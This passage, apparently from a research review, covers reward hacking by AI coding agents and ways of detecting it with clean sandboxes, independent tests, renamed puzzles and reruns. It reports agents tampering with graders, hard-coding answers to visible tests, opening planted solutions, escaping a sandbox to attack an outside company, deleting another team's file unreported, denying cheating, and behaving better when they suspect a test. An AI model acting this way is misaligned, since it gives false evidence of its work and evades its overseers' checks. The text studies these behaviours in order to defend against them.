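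Runs with tampering or fitted outputs passed less often than average. The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that hardening the environments reduced the advantage of these shortcuts. That may be right, but the lower pass rate doesn't show that the shortcuts were useless. If the agent altered the grading machinery only on tasks it would otherwise pass 30% of the time, and doing so raised this to 41%, those runs would still pass less often than average even though the tampering had helped. Gui found that agents cheat more on hard tasks, so the comparison probably makes cheating look less effective than it is.

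Retrieving a published solution was the clear exception. The Qwen Team's results on three public benchmarks support this, with a monitor flagging runs mainly for seeking out the original fix. On SWE-Bench Pro, it flagged 30.6% of runs, and 20.6% of all runs were both flagged and successful. So about 67% of the flagged runs passed, compared with about 48% of the others. The pass rate could also stay high during training while the share of honest passes fell, so the pass rate alone would not reveal the change.

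Agents have also escaped their sandboxes. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. A separately built sandbox might not have had the same escape route, but agents this capable might have found another.

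### Outputs fitted to visible tests

An agent that can see the tests can write a program that returns the expected answers without doing the general calculation. This was the most common behavior in the Qwen Team's analysis, occurring in 30% of runs. The grader is supposed to accept only programs that solve the problem, but it checks too few cases to reject programs that only return the expected answers.

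A second implementation probably catches memorized answers more reliably than any other exploit. A program that has memorized the answers to ten test cases will fail almost any other case, and two teams writing tests independently will seldom choose all the same cases. The held-back cases in *EvilGenie* catch memorized answers in the same way, but they come from the same source as the visible cases and would share any mistake in it.

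Luo and colleagues describe a case from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that tests agents on command-line work, in which the user had revealed only the first six characters of the correct result. The agent added a made-up constant to its calculation and got a result that began with those characters. Since the constant had nothing to do with the task, the same calculation would almost certainly have failed in a second version of the task with a different answer.

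### When the task text is vague

Some environments reward bad work or reject good work because the instructions and the tests don't match. The Qwen Team found instructions that were only a few words long, and others that referred to private discussions the agent couldn't read. Some tests checked features missing from the instructions, and others required the program to reproduce a typo from the original fix.

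A second team's environment would very likely lack the typing error, so a legitimate program could fail in the first environment and pass in the second. But if an instruction were missing, both teams would have to guess what was intended, and if they guessed differently, their graders would give different results for programs that exploit nothing.

Luo and colleagues describe a milder case, in which an agent had to add seven tests to an existing file but passed after putting them in a new one. They counted the pass as unearned but not as reward hacking, because they saw no sign that the agent was trying to fool the grader. Another grader might have caught the mistake by checking the file name, or might have missed it too.

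Text can also omit something that people consider obvious. In a scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Any environment that measures only free space would give the agent full marks.

### Planting faults on purpose

In all these studies, somebody has to decide afterwards whether the agent cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this by wrapping an existing environment in software that adds a known weakness. The software records every time the agent uses the weakness, so no judge has to interpret the agent's reasoning.

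One study had twelve models each play 21 text games, with five series of three rounds per game. In some games, the agent could find a file with the solution. In others, it could read the game's source code, which contained a planted bug. In some two-player games, it could read or change the opponent's instructions. A series counted as cheating if the agent used a planted weakness at least once.

On average, the models exploited the planted bugs in 34.8% of series and opened the hidden solutions in 12.7%, but rates varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the bugs least often, in 8% of series, but it changed the opponent's instructions in 31.4%. No other model did so in more than 6%. Five models also played easier and harder versions of three of the games, and most cheated more on the harder versions.

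In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) did the same with the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench. They added a folder to each sandbox with the reference solution and the grader's tests, and logged every access to it. Five models tried every task under five conditions, from no warning to an explicit ban on reading the folder. The table shows how often each model opened the planted files.

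| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told of a possible leak | Told not to access solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

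The researchers consider the second condition the most realistic because developers can tell an agent not to cheat but can't mention a leak they don't know about. Four of the five models cheated about half as often with that instruction as with no instruction, while Gemini cheated more often.

The first column needs careful interpretation because a note in the folder says the files are there to validate the benchmark but doesn't forbid opening them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 stated in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The pass is still misleading as a benchmark result, but the model didn't deceive anyone. In one run in the last column, GLM-5.2 executed files from the folder and then reasoned that the instruction forbade only reading them.

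The paper states that the method's main limit is that it records only the planted weaknesses. An agent that cheats in some other way counts as honest, so the true rate of cheating could be higher. Opening a file also doesn't show that the agent needed it to pass. An agent could read the solution to a task it would have solved anyway, and its score wouldn't fall in an environment without the folder.

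### Why rates differ between test suites

The widest recent comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It lists 20 models by how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. Each model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which its agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

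GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Faisal reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, followed by 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had rates of 4.1%, and the four models with downloadable weights ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%, so a model's developer is a poor guide to its rate.

The highest and lowest rates are too far apart to be due to chance, but small differences mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model would score 4% whether it always cheated in one scenario and never in the others, or cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, though it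 also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Cheating rates are very different on other suites, even for the same model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents' abilities, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, but in only 0.7% on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks. Luo and colleagues relay METR's suggestion that the agent could see the scoring code more easily on RE-Bench. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni found an even larger gap when they ran four of their models on two other suites. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task text and an agent can pass only by disobeying it, but on at most 2% on EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often with the planted folder and least often on ImpossibleBench.

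Much of this depends on the environment. An agent can read a hidden solution only if the environment contains one, and it has little reason to cheat on a task it can easily solve. Instructions also matter, as the planted folders showed.

The rest comes from how people count. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 runs and cheats in 10 of those 40. It has cheated in 10% of its runs, the kind of figure Gray Swan reports, but in 25% of its passes. If a benchmark counts a task as soon as any passing run on it involved cheating, as Luo and colleagues do, and each task has three passing runs, the rate becomes

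1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%,

assuming that cheating in one run doesn't make it more likely in the next.

METR's figures from 2026 also count different things. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) counts only successful runs on tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, and finds cheating in at least 16% of them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) quotes a METR result based on attempts, in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat about 80% of the time on early tasks from a suite called MirrorCode. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and counted how many cheated. All five did at least once, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and most denied it when asked.

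Cheating can also distort estimates of a model's ability. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes about half the time. In June 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more than any other public model METR had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. eWEEK reported in July 2026 that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure reliable.

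## Checking coding agents' work with a second, separately built grader

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and repeatedly improve CUDA kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on Nvidia's chips. Sakana reported that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common ones, but outsiders who reran the published code didn't find these speedups. Sakana then added a statement to its announcement, saying that the system had found a way to cheat. A flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory had let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The system had also found other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana made its evaluation more robust and said it would revise its paper.

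The outsiders didn't have to run Sakana's system again, because they could test the finished kernels. A tester can regrade a coding agent's work in two ways, either by running the original tests in a clean sandbox or by using tests that somebody else has written. A more demanding check is to rebuild the environment and have the agent do the task again. Each practice exposes a different kind of fault:

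| Practice | Fault it can expose | Fault it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running the same tests in a clean sandbox | The agent could alter the grader or the software around it | The tests check too little |
| Grading with separately written tests | The original tests check too little | The environment leaked a correct solution |
| Running the agent again in a rebuilt environment | The environment leaked a solution | The rebuilt environment has the same leak |

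### The same tests in a clean sandbox

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection separated graders from agents while training its open-weight model Beam. For command-line tasks, the grader at first ran in the same sandbox as the agent. Reflection found that this setup generally didn't withstand reward hacking, so it gave the graders their own clean sandboxes. For software tasks, it extracted the agent's code changes and applied them in a separate environment, so anything else the agent altered wasn't carried over. The report gives no figures for how much cheating this prevented. Reflection also had a model inspect every passing submission for signs of reward hacking, so it evidently didn't think separation was enough.

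Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured the effect of separation on 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench. For each task, they checked where the reference solution wrote files to decide what to copy from the agent's sandbox into a second one. They deliberately selected files broadly at first, usually including the agent's whole working folder. They then ran the original tests in the second sandbox.

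They then repaired the graders. A fairly weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each grader's code and looked for ways to pass without doing the task. When it succeeded, a fixer model changed the grader or the list of files the agent could submit, and the search began again, for up to 15 rounds. Every repair had to pass a review. After each repair, the grader still had to accept known honest solutions, and an agent that hadn't seen the grader still had to be able to solve the task.

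Three stronger models then tried to cheat on each version of the tasks. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 succeeded.

| What Opus 5 knew | Shared sandbox | Clean sandbox | Clean sandbox, repaired grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the task | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Moving the tests to a clean sandbox disabled most of the published exploits but made almost no difference when Opus 5 could read the grader's code. With the code, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better in the clean sandbox (89.9%) than in the original one (82.4%). The exploits that still worked must have relied on the agent's submitted files or on gaps in the tests, and a tester who compared scores from the two sandboxes would have missed them.

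These success rates come from models told to cheat, so they don't indicate how often ordinary agents cheat. The models also made new attempts against each version, so the fall from 69.9% to 30.1% doesn't show how much of the work that passed in the shared sandbox would have failed in the clean one. That share could be larger, since an agent facing a clean sandbox can look for another way to cheat.

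A task based on the astronomy library Astropy shows how a clean sandbox can fail. The first separated version copied the agent's whole project folder, including test files that could replace the real ones. The fixer then admitted only the file the agent was supposed to change and gave the grader its own tests. But the grader still had to run the agent's code, and new attacks used that step to interfere with the comparison of results. It took several more repairs before Opus 5, which could see the grader's code, failed in all three of its attempts. *Avalon-M1* (2026) makes the general point that a separate sandbox restricts what submitted work can do while it runs, but not what the work contains.

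In *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), agents build and extend a program over 5 to 15 steps, and a grader in a separate container tests a copy of the program after each step. The researchers attacked their own graders during development, and some attacks also succeeded despite the separation. In one, the submitted program kept running in the background and overwrote its own score. In another, a function from an encryption library stored its answers to repeated inputs and so seemed to run 194 times faster than the original, while the reference solution was 38 times faster. Something similar happened to Sakana. No change of sandbox would have exposed the stored answers, so the researchers had to change the test to use different inputs each time the grader measures the speed.

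Zeng, Zhong and colleagues also tested GPU kernels on 53 tasks from the KernelBench benchmark. Opus 5's success rate at cheating fell from 93.1% to 3.1% when the grading and timing code ran separately and Opus 5 knew only the task. When it could read the grader's code, it still succeeded 92.5% of the time.

Separating the grader from the agent is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and stops many exploits. *BenchShield* (2026) reports that, for each of four classes of exploit, a separate grading environment protects 82% to 95% of the benchmark packages exposed to that class. Hiding the grader's files from the agent alone provides most of the protection against agents that read what they shouldn't.

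### Tests written by somebody else

Tests that check too little pass faulty work in any sandbox. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site. They took 20,375 submissions to 106 problems, all accepted by the site's official tests, and had five coding agents write new tests for each problem. Each agent saw only the problem and one correct solution, not the official tests or the submissions.

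When a submission fails a new test, the test itself may be wrong. Xie and colleagues therefore used an expected answer only if eight accepted solutions to the problem agreed on it, and resolved disagreements with slow programs that try every possibility. A separate program, written from the problem statement alone, rejected inputs that the problem doesn't allow.

The tests written by OpenAI's Codex exposed 589 faulty submissions, or 2.9% of those the site had accepted. All five agents together exposed 906, or 4.4%. Each agent alone exposed between 514 and 597, so even the best missed about a third of what the five found together. A second grader's acceptance is therefore only moderate evidence that a program is correct.

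The official tests were nevertheless slightly better overall. Xie and colleagues reran them on submissions that AtCoder had originally rejected. The official tests caught 93.6% of those with logic errors, while the agents' tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2%. Codex's tests missed 1,136 submissions that the official tests caught. Using both sets exposes more faults than using either alone.

People wrote all these submissions and had no way to practice on the official tests. An agent trained on a set of tests has had many chances to learn what those tests miss, so a second set might expose faults in more than 4.4% of its work.

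Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, looked for weak graders without writing second ones. They ran solutions of known quality through the official graders of several benchmarks and looked for wrong verdicts:

- In Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, 27 of 82 graders accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. A grader for a data-processing task compared only five totals, so it gave full marks even when every transaction had gone to an "unknown customer".
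- In DeepSWE, a set of software tasks, the researchers removed one block of changes at a time from the reference solution. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete solutions still got full marks.
- In τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, an agent that did nothing at all got full marks on 23 of the airline tasks.

The audit shows how much a second grader could help, but not how much it would catch. A second team would probably have checked which customer each transaction belonged to. But it might well have left out some of the same checks as DeepSWE's graders, because both teams would tend to overlook details that the task description mentions only in passing.

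A good second grader needs test cases with known answers. One task in the audit asks for a program that locates damage on a plate from ultrasonic signals. The sandbox includes a placeholder program that always returns the center of the plate. Zhang and colleagues had a coding agent write a grader for this task, but the grader checked only that the answer was a point on the plate, so it accepted the placeholder. When they gave the same agent their own instructions for writing graders, it wrote one that simulated damage at three chosen points and measured how far off each answer was. The placeholder failed at the first point.

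The tests should also come from someone other than the agent that did the work. In one run of *Multi-step SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a page-layout engine that passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. The public tests included two such cases, and the hidden tests included 22. Zeng, Liu and Lin found that tests an agent writes for itself tend to confirm its misreading of the specification, while agents in successful runs more often compared their output with that of an independent program. Having a second agent write the tests is safer, but it may misread the specification in the same way, just as many of the AI-written missile-defense programs shared the circle mistake.

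Better tests can't catch an agent that copied a correct fix. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) points out that many real requirements concern how the agent reached the final state, which no test of that state can check. Its solution is a program outside the agent's reach that records and signs each action as it happens. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) scores each run twice. A grader outside the sandbox checks the answers on hidden data, and a separate program searches the log of commands and file accesses for exploits, so a run can count as both correct and exploitative.

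### Renaming the objects in a task

Sometimes a tester can expose a weak grader without writing a second one. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) did this with logic puzzles about trains. In a simple example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The model has to find a general rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

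The ordinary grader checks only whether the answer assigns each train the right direction, so it also accepts an answer that merely lists the trains, such as "train0 goes east and train1 goes west." Helff and colleagues use *isomorphic perturbation testing* to distinguish such lists from general rules. They change train0 to t1 and train1 to t2, rename the cars as well, and keep the colors the same. Then they check the model's original answer against the renamed puzzle. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it uses the old train names. The method also catches answers that only look like general rules, such as one from GPT-5 that named particular cars instead of a property they shared.

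Renaming changes the task rather than adding a second implementation. The same kind of check runs both times, and only the names in the puzzle differ, so the method is related to metamorphic testing. A program written by another team to check the directions would also have accepted the list, since the directions are right. Renaming would miss a bug in the grader that affects both versions of the puzzle. It would also miss a rule that fits these trains by coincidence, for instance if every eastbound train happened to be short.

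Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 puzzles to a range of models, most of them well behind today's best. The table shows how many of each model's answers passed the ordinary check but failed after the renaming, and how many of the 250 hardest puzzles the model solved with a rule that still worked after the renaming.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
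| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0 | 0% |
| Ministral 3, three sizes | 0 | 2% to 7% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1% |

GPT-5 nano took 184 shortcuts on the hardest puzzles. The ordinary grader would have credited it with solving about 77% of those puzzles instead of 3%. Giving GPT-5 mini more time to think led it to solve more puzzles and also take more shortcuts.

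Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic graders take such shortcuts. All the shortcuts in their results come from models they place in this group, although they had to presume the training method for OpenAI's models. But such training doesn't always produce shortcuts, because the two Olmo 3 models had it and took none. Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same training than Olmo 3 32B, took 13.

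A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained two copies of one Olmo model on the puzzles, rewarding one based on the ordinary check and the other based on the check after renaming. In the first copy, the scores on the two checks began to diverge after about 250 training steps, and after 500 steps the ordinary score was about 3.5 points higher, out of a maximum of 10. In the second copy, the two scores stayed close throughout. Renaming therefore removed the incentive to list trains, at least for a small model in a short training run.

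### When the second grader is wrong

When two graders disagree, the second may be the one at fault. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes ReviveBench, a benchmark whose tasks are to get old scientific software running again and to rebuild engineering programs from public specifications. While building it, the researchers recorded 28 defects in their own graders and the material behind them. Of these, 24 made a grader reject correct work and two made it accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

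Some graders required more accuracy than the specified method could deliver. The researchers solved each case with that method, compared its error with the permitted error, and found four tolerances it couldn't meet. Another grader required currency figures to include a scale factor that the specification never defined. Three models had independently produced identical figures without it, so the researchers looked for a mistake in the benchmark.

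Agreement of this kind is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that the grader is wrong. In another case, four programs agreed on an area that differed from the reference value, and the reference value was right. The areas differed because one part of the benchmark repaired a self-crossing shape before measuring it and another part didn't.

The other two mistakes, in which graders accepted bad work, are harder to notice because people investigate passes less readily than failures. The true share of graders that accept bad work may therefore be higher than two in 28. In a task on fluid flow, a 134-line program got full marks without simulating anything. It evaluated formulas printed in the specification and reported an error of zero, which the grader accepted. A second grader that recomputed the error from the program's output could have exposed this.

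Careful checking removed many false alarms from the AtCoder audit. Codex's tests initially flagged 729 accepted submissions with reproducible errors. Xie and colleagues withdrew 125 of these because the expected answer was wrong (123 of them on a single problem) and another 15 because the outputs differed only by rounding. So about 19% of the flags came from errors in the audit rather than in the submissions. Across all five agents, the researchers also discarded 1,094 submissions that had failed only on inputs the problem didn't allow, more than the 906 they confirmed.

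Graders that AI models write for more open-ended tasks are much less reliable. Zhang and colleagues compared the verdicts of such graders with official verdicts that they had checked. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of verdicts that agree and p_e is the share that would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Graders written with their method reached 0.79 on the customer-service tasks but only 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, where they accepted just 45% of the reference solutions. They rejected 89% of the cut or corrupted solutions that the official tests also rejected. (A grader that gave no verdict counted as wrong.)

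Suppose a tester used such a grader as a second opinion on work that had passed the official tests, and that 10% of this work was actually wrong. After the second grader rejects a piece of work, the probability that it is wrong is

(0.1 × 0.89) / (0.1 × 0.89 + 0.9 × 0.55) ≈ 0.15.

The rejection raises the tester's suspicion only from 10% to 15%. Even 15% may be too high, because wrong work that passes the official tests is probably harder to recognize than the wrong work in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that official graders more often make the opposite mistake and accept wrong work. This makes the two kinds of grader complementary, but it also means that most of their disagreements would be false alarms.

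Transferring a solution to a clean sandbox can also cause false alarms. In one task that Zeng and colleagues repaired, a change to the list of permitted files worked for all 11 known solutions, but a new, honest solution failed because it needed a file that was no longer on the list. When the researchers left out the checks that catch such mistakes, the pass rate for Opus 5's honest attempts fell from 91.2% to 71.2%.

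Reflection used agents to look for graders that were too strict. An agent tried to write a different solution that fit the task description, and if the tests rejected it, the task was ambiguous. This gives a tester more information than a disagreement between two graders, because the rejected solution shows what the tests require beyond the task description.

### Running the agent again

Finding out whether an agent would have succeeded without a leaked solution requires running it again without the leak. Cursor and Scale AI did this in the cases described earlier, but in repaired copies of the original environments rather than ones that another team had built.

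ReviveBench includes a rerun with a larger change, for a task in which the agent has to rebuild the deleted core of a package for analyzing gene activity. Models may have seen the original code in training, so Liu and colleagues made a second version with new names for all the functions, files and other parts. The three models passed four of five attempts at the original version and all six at the renamed one. On a scale where 1 means identical, their code's similarity to the deleted code was between 0.51 and 0.96 for the original version and between 0.03 and 0.44 for the renamed one. The models could evidently do the task without reproducing the original code, although they may still have remembered the method. But the two versions share most of their code, so a bug in one would probably be in the other.

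This is weak evidence for rerunning agents in rebuilt environments. Where scores fell, the researchers had removed a known leak, which is easier than exposing an unknown one. These cases also don't show how often honest agents would fail in an environment that another team wrote from the same description.

Agents may also behave differently in a second environment because they think it is a test, in which case the fourth premise fails. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task with a tempting shortcut, telling the model the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The related model Mythos 5.2 shows signs of the same sensitivity. cheema (2026),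 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. If a rebuilt sandbox looks more like a test than the original, an agent may stop cheating and score lower there even if both sandboxes have the same bugs.
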